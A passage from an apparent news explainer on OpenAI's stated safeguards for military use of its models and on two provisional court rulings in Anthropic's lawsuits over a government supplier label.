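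OpenAI pointed to other protections. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department can't loosen the terms by rewriting the directive. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction is more concrete than the clause, though a drone with a good radio link might still be able to use a model in the cloud.

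Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Their first rulings went in different directions:

- On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the label that Hegseth had applied under one procurement law. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. If the department didn't trust Claude, she observed, it could simply stop using it.
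- On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate label under another law while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the department's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses.

Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. Neither decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select a target or how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.
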